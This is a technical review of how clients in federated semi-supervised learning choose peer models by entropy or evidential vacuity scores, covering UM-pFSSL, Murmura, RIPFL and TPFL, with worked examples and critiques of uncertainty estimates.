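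UM-pFSSL's lead shrinks as clients become more alike. Shi and colleagues explain that when all clients have similar data, the client with the most labelled data dominates everyone's helper list, so each client draws on fewer sources. When clients differ, each helper is confident about only some of the unlabelled examples, so more helpers contribute. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits. If all clients have similar data, almost any honest peer will do and a single shared model suits everyone, so choosing peers gains little. Shi and colleagues also write that UM-pFSSL benefits from differences between clients. Its lead does grow as clients become more different, but its own accuracy falls, from 81.49% to 79.00% on Fashion-MNIST as α drops from 10 to 0.5.

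To find out which part of the score mattered, Shi and colleagues ran the method with each part alone. The last column of this table adds, for comparison, federated averaging with FixMatch, which has no helpers at all:

| Dataset and α | Accuracy alone | Entropy alone | Both | No helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 | 71.39 | 73.25 | 79.00 | 75.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 75.11 | 77.74 | 80.93 | 76.78 |
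| Fashion-MNIST, 5 | 76.39 | 78.25 | 81.16 | 78.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 76.83 | 79.19 | 81.49 | 79.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 41.97 | 45.82 | 51.14 | 46.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 46.16 | 48.93 | 52.24 | 46.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 47.63 | 49.32 | 52.83 | 52.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 47.95 | 50.47 | 54.03 | 53.04 |

Scoring peers by entropy beat scoring them by accuracy in all eight settings, by 1.7 to 3.9 points. This is the paper's best evidence that entropy on unlabelled data carries useful information about peers, but it is less surprising given how few labels the accuracy scores relied on. A Fashion-MNIST client had about 490 training images on average, so one with labels for 5% of them would have judged its peers' accuracy on about 25 images.

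However, entropy alone did worse than using no helpers in six of the eight settings, and it never matched the best rival. The method needed both parts to perform best. One likely reason is that the labelled shares were mostly near 0 or 1, so μ acted as a switch that made well-labelled clients choose by accuracy and poorly labelled ones by entropy. If so, the good results depend on many clients having plenty of labels, and a federation where every client resembles the city hospital would get results closer to those in the "entropy alone" column.

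The ablation also lacks a version with randomly chosen helpers, so it's unclear how much of UM-pFSSL's advantage comes from choosing the right peers and how much from averaging any few peers' models and letting the most certain one label each example.

Shi and colleagues list poisoned pseudo-labels from dishonest peers as a threat and offer the trust score as protection. None of their experiments includes a malicious client, not even one that flips labels.

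### What the search costs

If every client that trained in a round first downloaded and scored all 99 peer models, 200 rounds would take 200,000 model transfers, including uploads. By the formula of Shi and colleagues, the search procedure takes at most 18,000, made up of 10,000 to refresh helpers, 6,000 to try new ones and 2,000 uploads. This is the basis for their claim that the procedure saves more than 90% of the communication.

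UM-pFSSL does reduce transfers, but only compared with an alternative that needs a very large number of them. Plain federated averaging with ten clients per round needs 4,000 transfers, one download and one upload for each client that trains. Shi and colleagues state that UM-pFSSL requires no more communication than its rivals, but this doesn't fit their own formula, since trying new helpers alone takes 6,000 downloads.

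Refreshing the helpers' models less often reduces overhead further but lowers accuracy, because the client relies on older copies. On Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.5, accuracy was 80.32% when the models were refreshed every round, 79.00% every ten rounds, and 73.21% every twenty. Longer searches always raised accuracy, with smaller gains after 30 rounds. Longer helper lists were useful when clients were alike but could do harm when they differed, which Shi and colleagues attribute to averaging the parameters of models trained on very different data.

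### Other ways to pick a labeller

Clients labelled data for one another before UM-pFSSL. In *SemiFed* (2021), the server sends each client the combined model and several other clients' models, and the client keeps a pseudo-label only if enough of them agree on it. UM-pFSSL doesn't require agreement, so one very certain helper can outweigh four that disagree with it. Later methods mostly moved away from this approach, either choosing peers on other grounds or combining their predictions again.

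*Ferrari* (2024) still has each client ask similar clients for labels, but ranks them by the similarity of their data distributions, using a Gaussian KD-tree. It uses confidence only to filter the resulting pseudo-labels. It also chooses how many models to send each client based on that client's resources, whereas earlier systems fixed the number in advance. On physical devices, it trained 1.2 to 5.5 times as fast as existing methods without losing accuracy.

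A client can also do without individual peers. In *Local or Global* (2023), the client labels each unlabelled example with its own model or the shared global one, whichever is more confident, and skips the example if neither passes a threshold. This removes the peer search and its downloads, and *Local or Global* reports a lead of 8–24% over other semi-supervised methods. However, the client still trusts the more confident model, and confidence is measured by the variance of the raw class scores. Doubling all of a model's scores quadruples this variance without changing the model's answers. *Mind the Gap*, which also compares the confidence of the local and global models, finds that differences between clients' data greatly lower the quality of pseudo-labels.

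Low confidence can also be taken as a sign that the example is irrelevant, rather than that the model is unreliable. In Aladwani and Anagnostopoulos's *Semi-Supervised Federated Learning over Relevant Heterogeneous Data*, a server trains a labelling model on its own correctly labelled data and sends it to the clients. If the model isn't confident about an example, the client treats the example as irrelevant to the task and leaves it out of training. A client in UM-pFSSL would lower the model's score instead. The right response depends on whose data define the task. The city hospital aims to diagnose its own patients, so it shouldn't discard their scans because a peer's model is uncertain about them.

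Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, made a larger change. Their clients all hold the same set of unlabelled examples and exchange predictions on it, never parameters, so they can use different kinds of model. Client $i$'s trust in peer $j$ is proportional to

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{\cos\big(f_i(x),\, f_j(x)\big)}{H\big(f_i(x)\big)},$$

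where $f_i(x)$ and $f_j(x)$ are the two models' class probabilities for example $x$, and the cosine is close to 1 when they are similar. The client labels each example with the trust-weighted average of everyone's predictions. In their explanation, Fan and colleagues say that examples should count more where the peer is confident, but the entropy in the formula is the client's own.

If the formula is right, a peer can't gain trust through confidence alone. Suppose the client's model gives (0.9, 0.1) for a scan. A peer that gives (0.99, 0.01) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the client, an uncertain peer at (0.5, 0.5) has 0.78, and a peer that gives (0.01, 0.99) has 0.12. In UM-pFSSL, the two confident peers would get the same score because their predictions have the same entropy. The drawback of using cosine similarity is that the client judges peers against its own model, even though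 it is looking for helpers because that model isn't good enough yet.

Fan and colleagues tested this with ten clients, two of which had trained on entirely wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the other eight averaged 60.8% accuracy with trust weighting and 59.6% with equal weights. With no bad clients, equal weights did slightly better, at 61.8% against 61.2%. The trust weights also even out during training, because once clients agree on the shared examples, there are no differences left to base trust on.

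Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) dropped the server and the search for the best labeller in *SemiDFL*. A client makes several altered copies of each unlabelled image, for example by rotating or cropping it. Its own model predicts the class of the first copy, models from randomly chosen members of its neighbourhood predict the others, and the client averages the predictions. It then sharpens the average towards the leading class and applies a confidence threshold, which is lower for classes with few confident predictions.

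The difference from UM-pFSSL is clearest when one model disagrees with the others. Suppose three models put the probability that a scan is healthy at 70%, 75% and 80%, and a fourth puts it at 2%. A client in UM-pFSSL would take the fourth model's prediction as its pseudo-label, because that prediction has the lowest entropy. Averaging the four gives a 57% probability of healthy, which a client with a high threshold would probably discard.

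On CIFAR-10 with labels for 5% of the data and very different clients, accuracy was 24.51% when clients labelled their own data without a threshold, 31.14% with an adaptive threshold and 49.63% with help from neighbours that nobody had scored. The last step also changed how clients set the threshold, so the neighbours' predictions may not account for all of the gain. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues compared their method with UM-pFSSL, so there is no direct test of whether averaging or agreement works better than choosing the most certain helper.

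When averaging parameters, Liu and colleagues gave more weight to neighbours with higher accuracy on synthetic images, instead of using entropy. The clients jointly train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and each client tests its own classifier on 100 images from it. On Fashion-MNIST, this gained between 0.2 and 4.2 points over constant weights. The method gives a client with no labels a rough measure of accuracy, although the generator may have learned from wrong pseudo-labels. A dishonest client could also report a higher accuracy than it measured, since each client tests its own model.

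## Evidential trust scores in networks without a server

Entropy rises on ambiguous data as well as on unfamiliar data. Rangwala and colleagues built Murmura, a framework for federated learning without a server, on the idea that evidential models can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Every client trains an evidential model and judges its neighbours' models largely by their vacuity, or uncertainty from lack of evidence, on the client's own data.

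Rangwala and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous input that captures a movement between two activities, such as getting up from a chair. A model that has learned both sitting and standing should output plenty of evidence for each, so its vacuity stays low even if its prediction is close to 50/50. A model that has learned neither should output little evidence for anything. They therefore treat high vacuity on a client's data as a sign of incompatibility, even when the predictions happen to be right.

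The three-class outputs (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4) show how this differs from scoring by entropy. Both have the maximum entropy, so an unlabelled client in UM-pFSSL would give a trust score of zero to a peer that always produced either one. Murmura also gives zero to a peer that always outputs (1, 1, 1), but it gives 0.5 to a peer that always outputs (4, 4, 4) if a third of that peer's predictions are right.

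High vacuity can have another cause, though. Rangwala and colleagues write that all models are highly uncertain early in training because they haven't converged. High vacuity therefore doesn't distinguish an incompetent peer from an incompatible one, which is the problem they see in comparing gradients. The city hospital could give low scores to both the barely trained clinic and the children's hospital. But Murmura rescores every neighbour in every round, so the clinic can still become a helper late in training, which it can't in UM-pFSSL.

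### One round of Murmura

Each round begins with local training on labelled examples. The network turns its raw score $z_k$ for each class into evidence $e_k = \exp(z_k)$, and its loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(y_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\right)^2 + \lambda_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\tilde\alpha$ is the list of Dirichlet parameters with the correct class's parameter reset to 1. The divergence is zero when the model outputs no evidence for wrong classes. Its weight $\lambda_t$ starts at zero and rises to its maximum, typically over the first half of the rounds. This is the loss of Sensoy and colleagues without the variance term.

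Minimizing the squared error lowers vacuity on familiar data. In a six-class problem, 4 units of evidence for the correct class and none for the others give that class a probability of 0.5, with a vacuity of 0.6. To reach a probability of 0.9, the model must output 44 units, which lowers vacuity to 0.12.

After training, each client sends its parameters to its neighbours and tests the models it receives on up to 100 of its own validation examples. At one pass per example, a client with 29 neighbours needs at most 2,900 passes per round, where Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per example would need 145,000. If the neighbour's model has mean vacuity $\bar u$ and accuracy $a$ on these examples, its trust score is

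$$s = (1-\bar u)\,(w a + 1 - w).$$

The accuracy weight $w$ is 0.5 by default. If $\bar u$ exceeds 0.7, the client also multiplies the score by $e^{-(\bar u - 0.7)}$ as a penalty.

The client then drops every neighbour whose score is below a threshold. With the default settings, the threshold in round $t$ of $T$ is

$$\tau_t = 0.3\left(1 - 0.5\,e^{-t/T}\right),$$

which rises from about 0.15 at the start to 0.245 at the end. The purpose of the lenient start is to avoid rejecting everyone while all the models are still uncertain. Although Rangwala and colleagues call the 0.3 an initial threshold, by their formula it is a ceiling that the threshold never reaches.

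Finally, the client averages the remaining neighbours' parameters, weighted by trust score, and mixes the result with its own in equal parts:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow 0.5\,\theta_i + 0.5\sum_j \frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k}\,\theta_j.$$

If no neighbour passes the threshold, the client keeps its own model unchanged.

The client needs labels to calculate $a$, and so to calculate the trust score. With $w = 0$, the score would depend only on vacuity and need no labels, but the ablation tested only 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so Murmura's results don't show whether an unlabelled client could choose its helpers by vacuity. The city hospital could measure vacuity on its 10,000 unlabelled scans and accuracy on its 40 labelled ones, but Murmura measures both on the same validation examples.

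### How bad a model can pass

The following hypothetical neighbours show how the score behaves at the default settings:

| Neighbour's model | Mean vacuity | Accuracy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the data and accurate | 0.1 | 95% | 0.88 |
| Familiar with the data, which are ambiguous | 0.1 | 60% | 0.72 |
| Always wrong and fully certain | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Untrained, with six classes and raw scores of zero | 0.5 | 17% | 0.29 |
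| Unfamiliar with the data and uncertain | 0.8 | 30% | 0.12 |

Only the last of these fails the test. The others all pass, even in the final round.

The always-wrong model scores 0.5 because accuracy can at most halve the score when $w = 0.5$. That score is more than twice the final round's threshold. Of the four accuracy weights in the ablation, only 0.9 would exclude such a model, because its score would fall to 0.1. At $w = 0.7$ it would score 0.3 and still pass.

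The untrained model passes because the exponential turns a raw score of zero into one unit of evidence. A network whose raw scores are all zero therefore has a parameter of 2 for each class and a vacuity of 0.5, although it has learned nothing. Vacuity approaches 1 only if the network outputs strongly negative raw scores for every class. Networks usually start with raw scores near zero, so vacuity early in training may be well below the level that the lenient threshold is meant to tolerate.

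The penalty for high vacuity makes little difference. It cuts a score by at most 26%, and it applies only to models whose scores are already below 0.3. In the final round, a perfectly accurate model fails at a mean vacuity of 0.744 with the penalty and 0.755 without it.

A peer can have near-zero accuracy even when nothing is wrong with it. Rangwala and colleagues describe their most skewed setting as one in which each client's data come mainly from one or two activities. An honest neighbour trained only on cycling and ironing could misclassify almost all of a client's walking data. The accuracy check can't exclude this neighbour at the default settings. The client drops it only if its mean vacuity exceeds about 0.69 in the first round or 0.51 in the last, so its exclusion depends on whether its evidence falls when the data are unfamiliar.

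If the evidence doesn't fall, the averaging weights protect the client only partly. Suppose a client has 5 compatible neighbours with scores of 0.9 and 24 neighbours whose models are certain and always wrong, with scores of 0.5. Those 24 get 73% of the weight among neighbours and make up 36% of the client's new model. With 28 good neighbours and one bad one, the bad one would make up about 1% of the new model.

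### Results on wearable sensors

Rangwala and colleagues simulated 30 clients, each connected to all the others, for 30 rounds, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The task was to recognise what a person was doing from sensor data, on three datasets:

- UCI HAR has motion data from the smartphones of 30 people doing six activities.
- PAMAP2 has data from three body-worn sensors on nine people doing 12 activities.
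- PPG-DaLiA has pulse and motion data from 15 people in everyday conditions, with eight activities.

They compared Murmura with plain averaging of all neighbours' models (FedAvg), BALANCE, UBAR and Sketchguard, which filters neighbours by the distance between compressed copies of their models. Only Murmura used evidential models, so its evidential loss could account for some of the difference in accuracy, apart from any benefit of choosing neighbours. The table shows how accuracy, in percent, changed when partition α fell from 1.0 to 0.1:

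| Method | UCI HAR | PAMAP2 | PPG-DaLiA | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 98.5 → 85.6 | 89.2 → 90.5 | 72.9 → 26.6 | 19.3 |
| BALANCE | 99.2 → 75.3 | 84.0 → 98.4 | 67.6 → 52.3 | 8.3 |
| Sketchguard | 99.0 → 94.4 | 92.1 → 97.9 | 67.6 → 54.2 | 4.1 |
| UBAR | 97.4 → 85.6 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 73.2 → 75.9 | 2.6 |
| Murmura | 98.4 → 95.4 | 90.0 → 98.8 | 72.6 → 63.9 | 0.9 |

Murmura's main result is an average accuracy drop of 0.9 points, against 19.3 for FedAvg. The average is this small because a gain of 8.8 points on PAMAP2 offset most of the losses of 3.0 on UCI HAR and 8.7 on PPG-DaLiA. If gains counted as zero, the average drop would be 3.9 points for both Murmura and UBAR.

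Accuracy on PAMAP2 rose for every method, including FedAvg, which doesn't choose neighbours, probably because skew makes each client's own task easier. If 90% of a client's data show one activity, a model that always predicts that activity is 90% accurate for that client. High accuracy at partition α 0.1 is therefore weak evidence of good collaboration.

Rangwala and colleagues call their α = 1.0 partition IID, but the clients' data still differ noticeably, so the comparison is between moderate and extreme skew. If the six activities are equally common and the shares are drawn in the usual way, a client's most common activity makes up about 41% of its data on average, compared with about 17% in IID data.

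Murmura compares better on absolute accuracy than on average drop. Its mean accuracy over the three datasets was the highest at every skew level, and at partition α 0.1 it was 86.0%, against 83.0% for UBAR. Its accuracy also varied less across clients, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points on UCI HAR at that setting, against 18.4 for FedAvg. Its lead was less consistent on individual datasets. It came first in four of the nine combinations of dataset and partition α, and on UCI HAR at partition α 1.0 only UBAR did worse.

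All of these experiments skewed the mix of activities. Rangwala and colleagues expect wearables to differ because of factors such as sensor placement and hardware, but these mostly change what the same activity looks like in the data, which is feature skew. Their framework can also split data by person, and UCI HAR has 30 people, one for each of the 30 clients, but they report no results for such a split. It remains an open question whether vacuity identifies compatible peers under feature skew.

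### Did clients gain from their neighbours?

Murmura's weakest result was on PPG-DaLiA at partition α = 0.1, where it reached 63.9%, compared with 75.9% for UBAR, which also uses labels. Rangwala and colleagues attribute this to large differences between people's physiological signals. They say few clients had compatible peers, so Murmura's conservative filter left clients training almost alone.

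This explanation has two problems. A split by activity normally mixes data from different people within each client, so differences between people wouldn't by themselves make clients incompatible. UBAR also did much better with the same peers available, which suggests that useful peers existed and that Murmura's score led it to reject them or give them too little weight. Murmura may also have accepted too many harmful peers. Counts of how many neighbours each client accepted would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

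The experiments also omit a more basic comparison, with clients that train alone. Rangwala and colleagues aimed for collaboration to beat isolated training whenever compatible peers exist, but none of their four baselines tests this. Isolated training can be hard to beat when each client's data cover only a few activities. Vaishnav and colleagues later added this baseline in DMTT, which extends Murmura to settings with attacks and keeps the score that uses labels. Clients that trained alone reached about 92% on UCI HAR at partition α 0.5, with only about 74 examples each on average.

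The same gap affects the claim that Murmura converges 7.4 times as fast as FedAvg. The comparison counts the rounds each method took to reach its own peak accuracy, an average of 4.0 for Murmura and 29.5 for FedAvg. Training stopped after 30 rounds, so FedAvg was often still improving at the end. A method that improves quickly and then stalls does well on this measure, and isolated training might too. Counting the rounds to a common target accuracy would be fairer.

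The early peak also means that the rising threshold had little time to affect the results. By round 4 it had risen only from 0.15 to 0.17. If the penalty on wrong evidence reached full weight in round 15, as the typical schedule implies, it was just over a quarter of its maximum in round 4.

In the ablation, Rangwala and colleagues changed one setting at a time and reported the mean accuracy and standard deviation over the values they tried:

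| Setting | Values tried | UCI HAR | PAMAP2 | PPG-DaLiA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy weight $w$ | 0.3 to 0.9 | 98.3 ± 0.3 | 97.1 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 0.4 |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.05 to 0.3 | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 97.3 ± 0.2 | 78.9 ± 0.2 |
| Vacuity level for the penalty | 0.3 to 0.9 | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 97.2 ± 0.1 | 78.7 ± 0.1 |
| Share of the client's own model | 0.3 to 0.9 | 98.3 ± 0.5 | 96.8 ± 1.4 | 79.1 ± 3.7 |

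They interpret the small deviations as robustness, which would be useful because the settings would not need tuning for each smartwatch. But the deviations would also be small if the trust score made little difference. The three settings that affect the score barely changed accuracy, and the setting with the largest effect controls only how much of its own model a client keeps.

One reason may be that most neighbours passed the threshold with similar scores. At equal vacuity, neighbours with accuracies of 60% and 90% would get weights of 46% and 54%. The default threshold was also the strictest one tried, so the ablation can't show whether stricter filtering would help. The paper doesn't give the partition α for this experiment, but the accuracies are close to those at α = 0.5. The results are therefore weak evidence about extreme skew, where the choice of neighbours should matter most.

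A more informative ablation would compare vacuity alone, accuracy alone and equal weights for all neighbours, using the same evidential models each time. Setting $w = 1$ wouldn't isolate accuracy, because the score would still contain the factor $1-\bar u$. Without these comparisons, it isn't clear what vacuity adds for a client that can already test its neighbours on labelled examples.

### Earlier evidential methods with a server

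Qin, Yang and colleagues used evidential models in federated learning before Murmura. Their 2023 paper, *Reliable and Interpretable Personalized Federated Learning*, presents RIPFL, a method that uses these models to decide which clients should contribute in each round. Each client's score is the vacuity of its own model on its own data. (They describe the score as a sum over examples but give it a range of 0 to 1, so they presumably mean an average.) The server includes all the clients with low vacuity and a random selection of the rest.

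RIPFL therefore uses vacuity as an indicator of competence. To judge compatibility, the server compares the clients' parameters, and it gives each client an average of the models most similar to its own. Clients with higher vacuity get an average of more models because they are assumed to need more help. During local training, each client multiplies the evidence from this averaged model by a constant and adds it to the evidence from its own model, so that it doesn't forget what it received.

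Qin and colleagues tested whether low vacuity identifies useful contributors by dividing 30 clients with CIFAR-10 data into 15 with lower vacuity and 15 with higher, then letting 20 contribute. Accuracy was 74.18% with 15 low-vacuity and 5 high-vacuity contributors, 72.25% with 10 of each, and 71.30% with 5 low-vacuity and 15 high-vacuity. This supports choosing contributors by vacuity when clients report it honestly. But they also found that clients with fewer classes tended to have lower vacuity because their tasks were easier, so low vacuity, like low self-reported entropy, doesn't show that a client's model will suit others.

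Qin and colleagues also briefly tested their method against attacks on clients' data, but they don't describe the attack or say how many clients it affected. Their method's accuracy fell from 74.52% to 73.58%, while that of federated averaging fell from 71.27% to 68.86%. They suggest that corrupted data raised the affected clients' vacuity and made the server less likely to select them. This works only if the affected clients still report their vacuity truthfully.

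In *TPFL*, Chen and Zhu (2024) reported that RIPFL failed to converge on their more skewed data. They saw evidence for a client's common classes grow without limit during training, so they penalised evidence above 10,000. They also replaced the theory behind RIPFL with subjective logic, a formal system in which an opinion combines belief in each class, remaining uncertainty and prior class proportions. The Dirichlet parameters become $\alpha_k = e_k + K a_k$, where $a_k$ is the prior share of class $k$. Equal priors give the usual $e_k + 1$, but a TPFL client learns its own priors. If its prior for cats is 0.5, its model gives cats a probability of 0.5 when there is no evidence. Replacing learned priors with equal ones lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 87.9%.

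In TPFL, the server scores every uploaded model by running it on 100 trusted inputs that deliberately differ from the clients' data. It discards models whose evidence is extremely large, then combines the remaining models' opinions and measures each model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the combined opinion, which requires no labels. Chen and Zhu call this divergence "model uncertainty", but it measures disagreement with the group, so a model with very low vacuity can have a high value.

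The server removes models whose divergence values are nearly identical, even when those values are low, on the assumption that coordinated attackers send near-copies of the same model. Honest clients with very similar data may also get nearly identical values and be removed. Even models that disagree with each other can have the same divergence from the group.

Chen and Zhu tested TPFL with 10% to 50% of 100 clients malicious, using five attacks meant to lower overall accuracy and no backdoor attacks. They describe its protection as similar to that of defences such as Krum and the median, although TPFL started from a higher accuracy. TPFL screened 100 clients' models in about 0.2 seconds, while Krum took 3.7 seconds.

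TPFL and Murmura treat very large evidence in opposite ways. Both use the same exponential. Chen and Zhu chose it for TPFL partly because it tends to produce enormous evidence when an attacker scales up a model's parameters, which the server can easily detect. A Murmura client would give such a model a higher trust score, because more evidence means lower vacuity.

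## When honest peers are confident and wrong

A client that trusts the least uncertain peer can choose badly even if every peer follows the protocol. To get from "this model is confident on my data" to "this model is safe to learn from", the client needs four premises:

1. If a model has low uncertainty on an input, it trained on inputs like that one.
2. If a model trained on inputs like the client's, it makes few errors by the client's own labels.
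3. Uncertainty values from different peers are on the same scale.
4. The client's unlabelled examples represent the cases for which it wants the model.

### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose the children's hospital's model diagnoses an enlarged heart from the heart's width alone. In arbitrary units, healthy children have a width of about 4 and sick children about 6, so the model learns to set the gap between its raw scores for "diseased" and "healthy" to $2(x-5)$, where $x$ is the width. It gives a typical sick child an 88% probability of disease, with an entropy of 0.365. It wrongly gives a healthy adult with a width of 9 a 99.97% probability of disease, with an entropy of 0.003, so it is far more certain about this misdiagnosis than about any typical child it trained on.

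Neural networks can be confident and wrong on data unlike their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, a widely used type, become almost fully confident as an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that even under milder shifts, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution, though deep ensembles performed best. Good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration on shifted data.

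Running several versions of a model helps only when the versions disagree. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses an earlier analysis that splits epistemic uncertainty into variance and bias. Variance is how much a model's predictions would change with different training data, and bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth. The spread between versions doesn't capture bias. If every version of the heart model were trained on children, they would all diagnose the adult with disease, and the small spread would make their epistemic uncertainty look low.

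A peer model's low uncertainty on a client's data does not mean that the peer was trained on similar data. High uncertainty is often a useful warning, but a client that picks the peer with the lowest uncertainty relies on that warning always appearing when the data is unfamiliar to the peer.

### What evidential models learn

Evidential models are supposed to do better here because they output little evidence for unfamiliar inputs, but critics question whether training can make the amount of evidence reflect unfamiliarity. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the proposed losses give a model no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers, argues that there seems to be no loss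 that would. Ordinary classifiers can be trained with losses that give them an incentive to output the true class probabilities, because doing so minimises the expected loss. But the labels in a training set don't show how uncertain a model should be about those probabilities.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, consider the proofs in the 2022 paper erroneous, but they reach a similar conclusion by another route. For several common evidential losses, they worked out exactly which Dirichlet distribution minimises the loss. If $\eta(x)$ is the list of true class probabilities for input $x$, the optimal parameters are

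$$\alpha(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta(x)}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on confident outputs. The number of training examples doesn't appear. The parameters add up to $K + 1/\lambda$, so the vacuity is $K/(K+1/\lambda)$ for every familiar input. With ten classes it is 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.01$, whether the model trained on a thousand examples or a million. When Shen and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of data, test accuracy rose while measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

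Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential models' uncertainties with a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is how much an ordinary model's prediction varies when it is retrained on new training sets of the same size. They used a synthetic two-class problem so that they could draw 100 such sets. Without a penalty, one family of losses drove the model towards complete certainty, and its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Another family gave very different uncertainties in repeated training runs on the same data. Adding a penalty stabilised both, but the uncertainties still differed substantially from the direct measure, especially where there were no training data. The paper describes the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training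 examples, whose size depends on the penalty's weight $\lambda$ and not on the model's actual epistemic uncertainty.

Murmura's loss has a related problem that affects its trust score directly. The loss can be lowest when a model outputs little or no evidence for an input that falls between two classes, whereas Rangwala and colleagues expect a model that has learned both sitting and standing to output plenty of evidence for each on such an input. Suppose there are only these two classes, and half of the inputs of some kind have each label. The squared error in the loss depends only on the mean prediction, so it is the same for Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50). The remaining term penalises evidence for the wrong class, and each class is wrong half the time for these inputs. The loss is therefore lowest with no evidence, which gives a vacuity of 1. With six classes and a penalty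 weight of 1, the optimal vacuity is still about 0.95. For an input whose label is never in doubt, the model can keep adding evidence without a penalty, so the optimal vacuity is zero.

At its optimum, this loss therefore makes vacuity on familiar data depend on label ambiguity, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Sensoy and colleagues' variance term would have somewhat rewarded evidence on ambiguous inputs, but Murmura omits it. The effect may be weaker in practice because training stops before the optimum and the penalty starts at zero. If the effect is substantial, a client with noisy data would reject peers whose models fit those data well, which might partly explain Murmura's weak result on PPG-DaLiA.

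Defenders of evidential learning can reply that it works despite the theoretical criticism. Jürgens and colleagues accept that it detects unfamiliar inputs well, because a model only has to be more uncertain about them than about familiar ones. Shen and colleagues also recommend treating evidential models as such detectors. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but still uses evidential learning as a heuristic, with early stopping and a penalty that encourages spread-out beliefs to keep the model from becoming too certain.

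This defence is reasonable for detection, its original purpose, because a detector compares many inputs under one model and the size of that model's uncertainty budget doesn't matter. But a client choosing a peer compares many models on the same inputs, and a difference in vacuity may only reflect a difference in $\lambda$ or in training time. Using the same settings for all peers reduces this problem. However, a clinic's barely trained model and a large hospital's model should then have similar vacuities at the optimum if they serve the same kind of patients, which makes vacuity a poor measure of competence.

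Hoarau gives another reason to doubt that vacuity can add much. He calls a two-class model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution over probabilities, the average prediction matches the observed frequency of the label. He proves that the spread of such a model's distribution gives no information about the label beyond the average prediction. If a peer's model were calibrated in this way on the client's data, the client could learn everything about its accuracy from its ordinary class probabilities. Vacuity can help only when the model is not epistemically calibrated, and even then the miscalibration may not make vacuity a useful guide to accuracy.

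### Two hospitals that label the same scans differently

Even a perfect measure of a peer model's familiarity with the inputs would not establish that its answers are right. Suppose the city hospital reports an enlarged heart when the heart takes up more than 50% of the width of the chest, and a neighbouring hospital does so above 55%. They have the same kinds of patients and the same scanners, and 12% of scans fall between the two limits. The neighbour's model has trained on a million scans and reproduces its hospital's rule perfectly and with complete certainty, so by the city hospital's rule it is wrong on that 12% of scans.

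This model is wrong on 12% of scans when judged by the city hospital's labels, yet its entropy is zero, its vacuity is low, and an ensemble of such models would agree. These measures are working correctly, because the model correctly predicts the label the neighbour would give each scan.

The domain-adaptation bound that Shi and colleagues use shows where the error is. The neighbour's model has no error on the neighbour's data, so the first term is zero. The two hospitals' scans have the same distribution, so the divergence is zero as well. All that remains is $\lambda_j$, the lowest combined error that a single model could achieve at both hospitals. (It has nothing to do with the penalty weight in evidential losses.) On a scan between the two limits, any answer is wrong at one hospital or the other, so the combined error can't be below 12%. Here the bound is exact:

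$$\epsilon_k(h) \;\le\; \underbrace{0}_{\text{peer's own error}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{divergence}} + \underbrace{0.12}_{\text{joint error}}.$$

Unlabelled scans can help estimate the divergence, but they contain no information about the joint error, because the scans would look the same if the neighbour used the city hospital's rule. In the worst case, two hospitals use opposite codes for "healthy" and "diseased". The divergence is still zero, but the joint error is 1, and the neighbour's confident model gets every scan wrong.

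Ben-David, Lu and colleagues generalized this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), showing that similar inputs do not guarantee successful learning from another distribution unless some available model also has low error on both. Shi and colleagues' score includes a proxy for the divergence and, for clients with labels, an accuracy term that can detect label disagreement. A client without labels has to assume that this joint error is small.

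The usual experiments can't show how often this assumption fails, because they divide one labelled dataset among simulated clients. Every client therefore inherits the same labelling rule, whatever the partition α. Hospitals don't share a single rule in this way. *TrustFed* (Kumar, Alam and Chakraborty, 2026) lists annotation practices among the ways in which medical institutions differ, although its own experiments also use simulated clients. A direct test would need peers with similar inputs but different labelling conventions, and the main studies of entropy and vacuity scores did not include such a test.

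### The most overconfident peer wins

Comparing peers also requires their uncertainties to mean the same thing. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores, or logits, by a constant $c$ above 1 works like temperature scaling with a divisor below 1. No diagnosis changes, but the entropy falls, because

$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -c\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the original logits under the current class probabilities. This is negative unless every class has the same logit.

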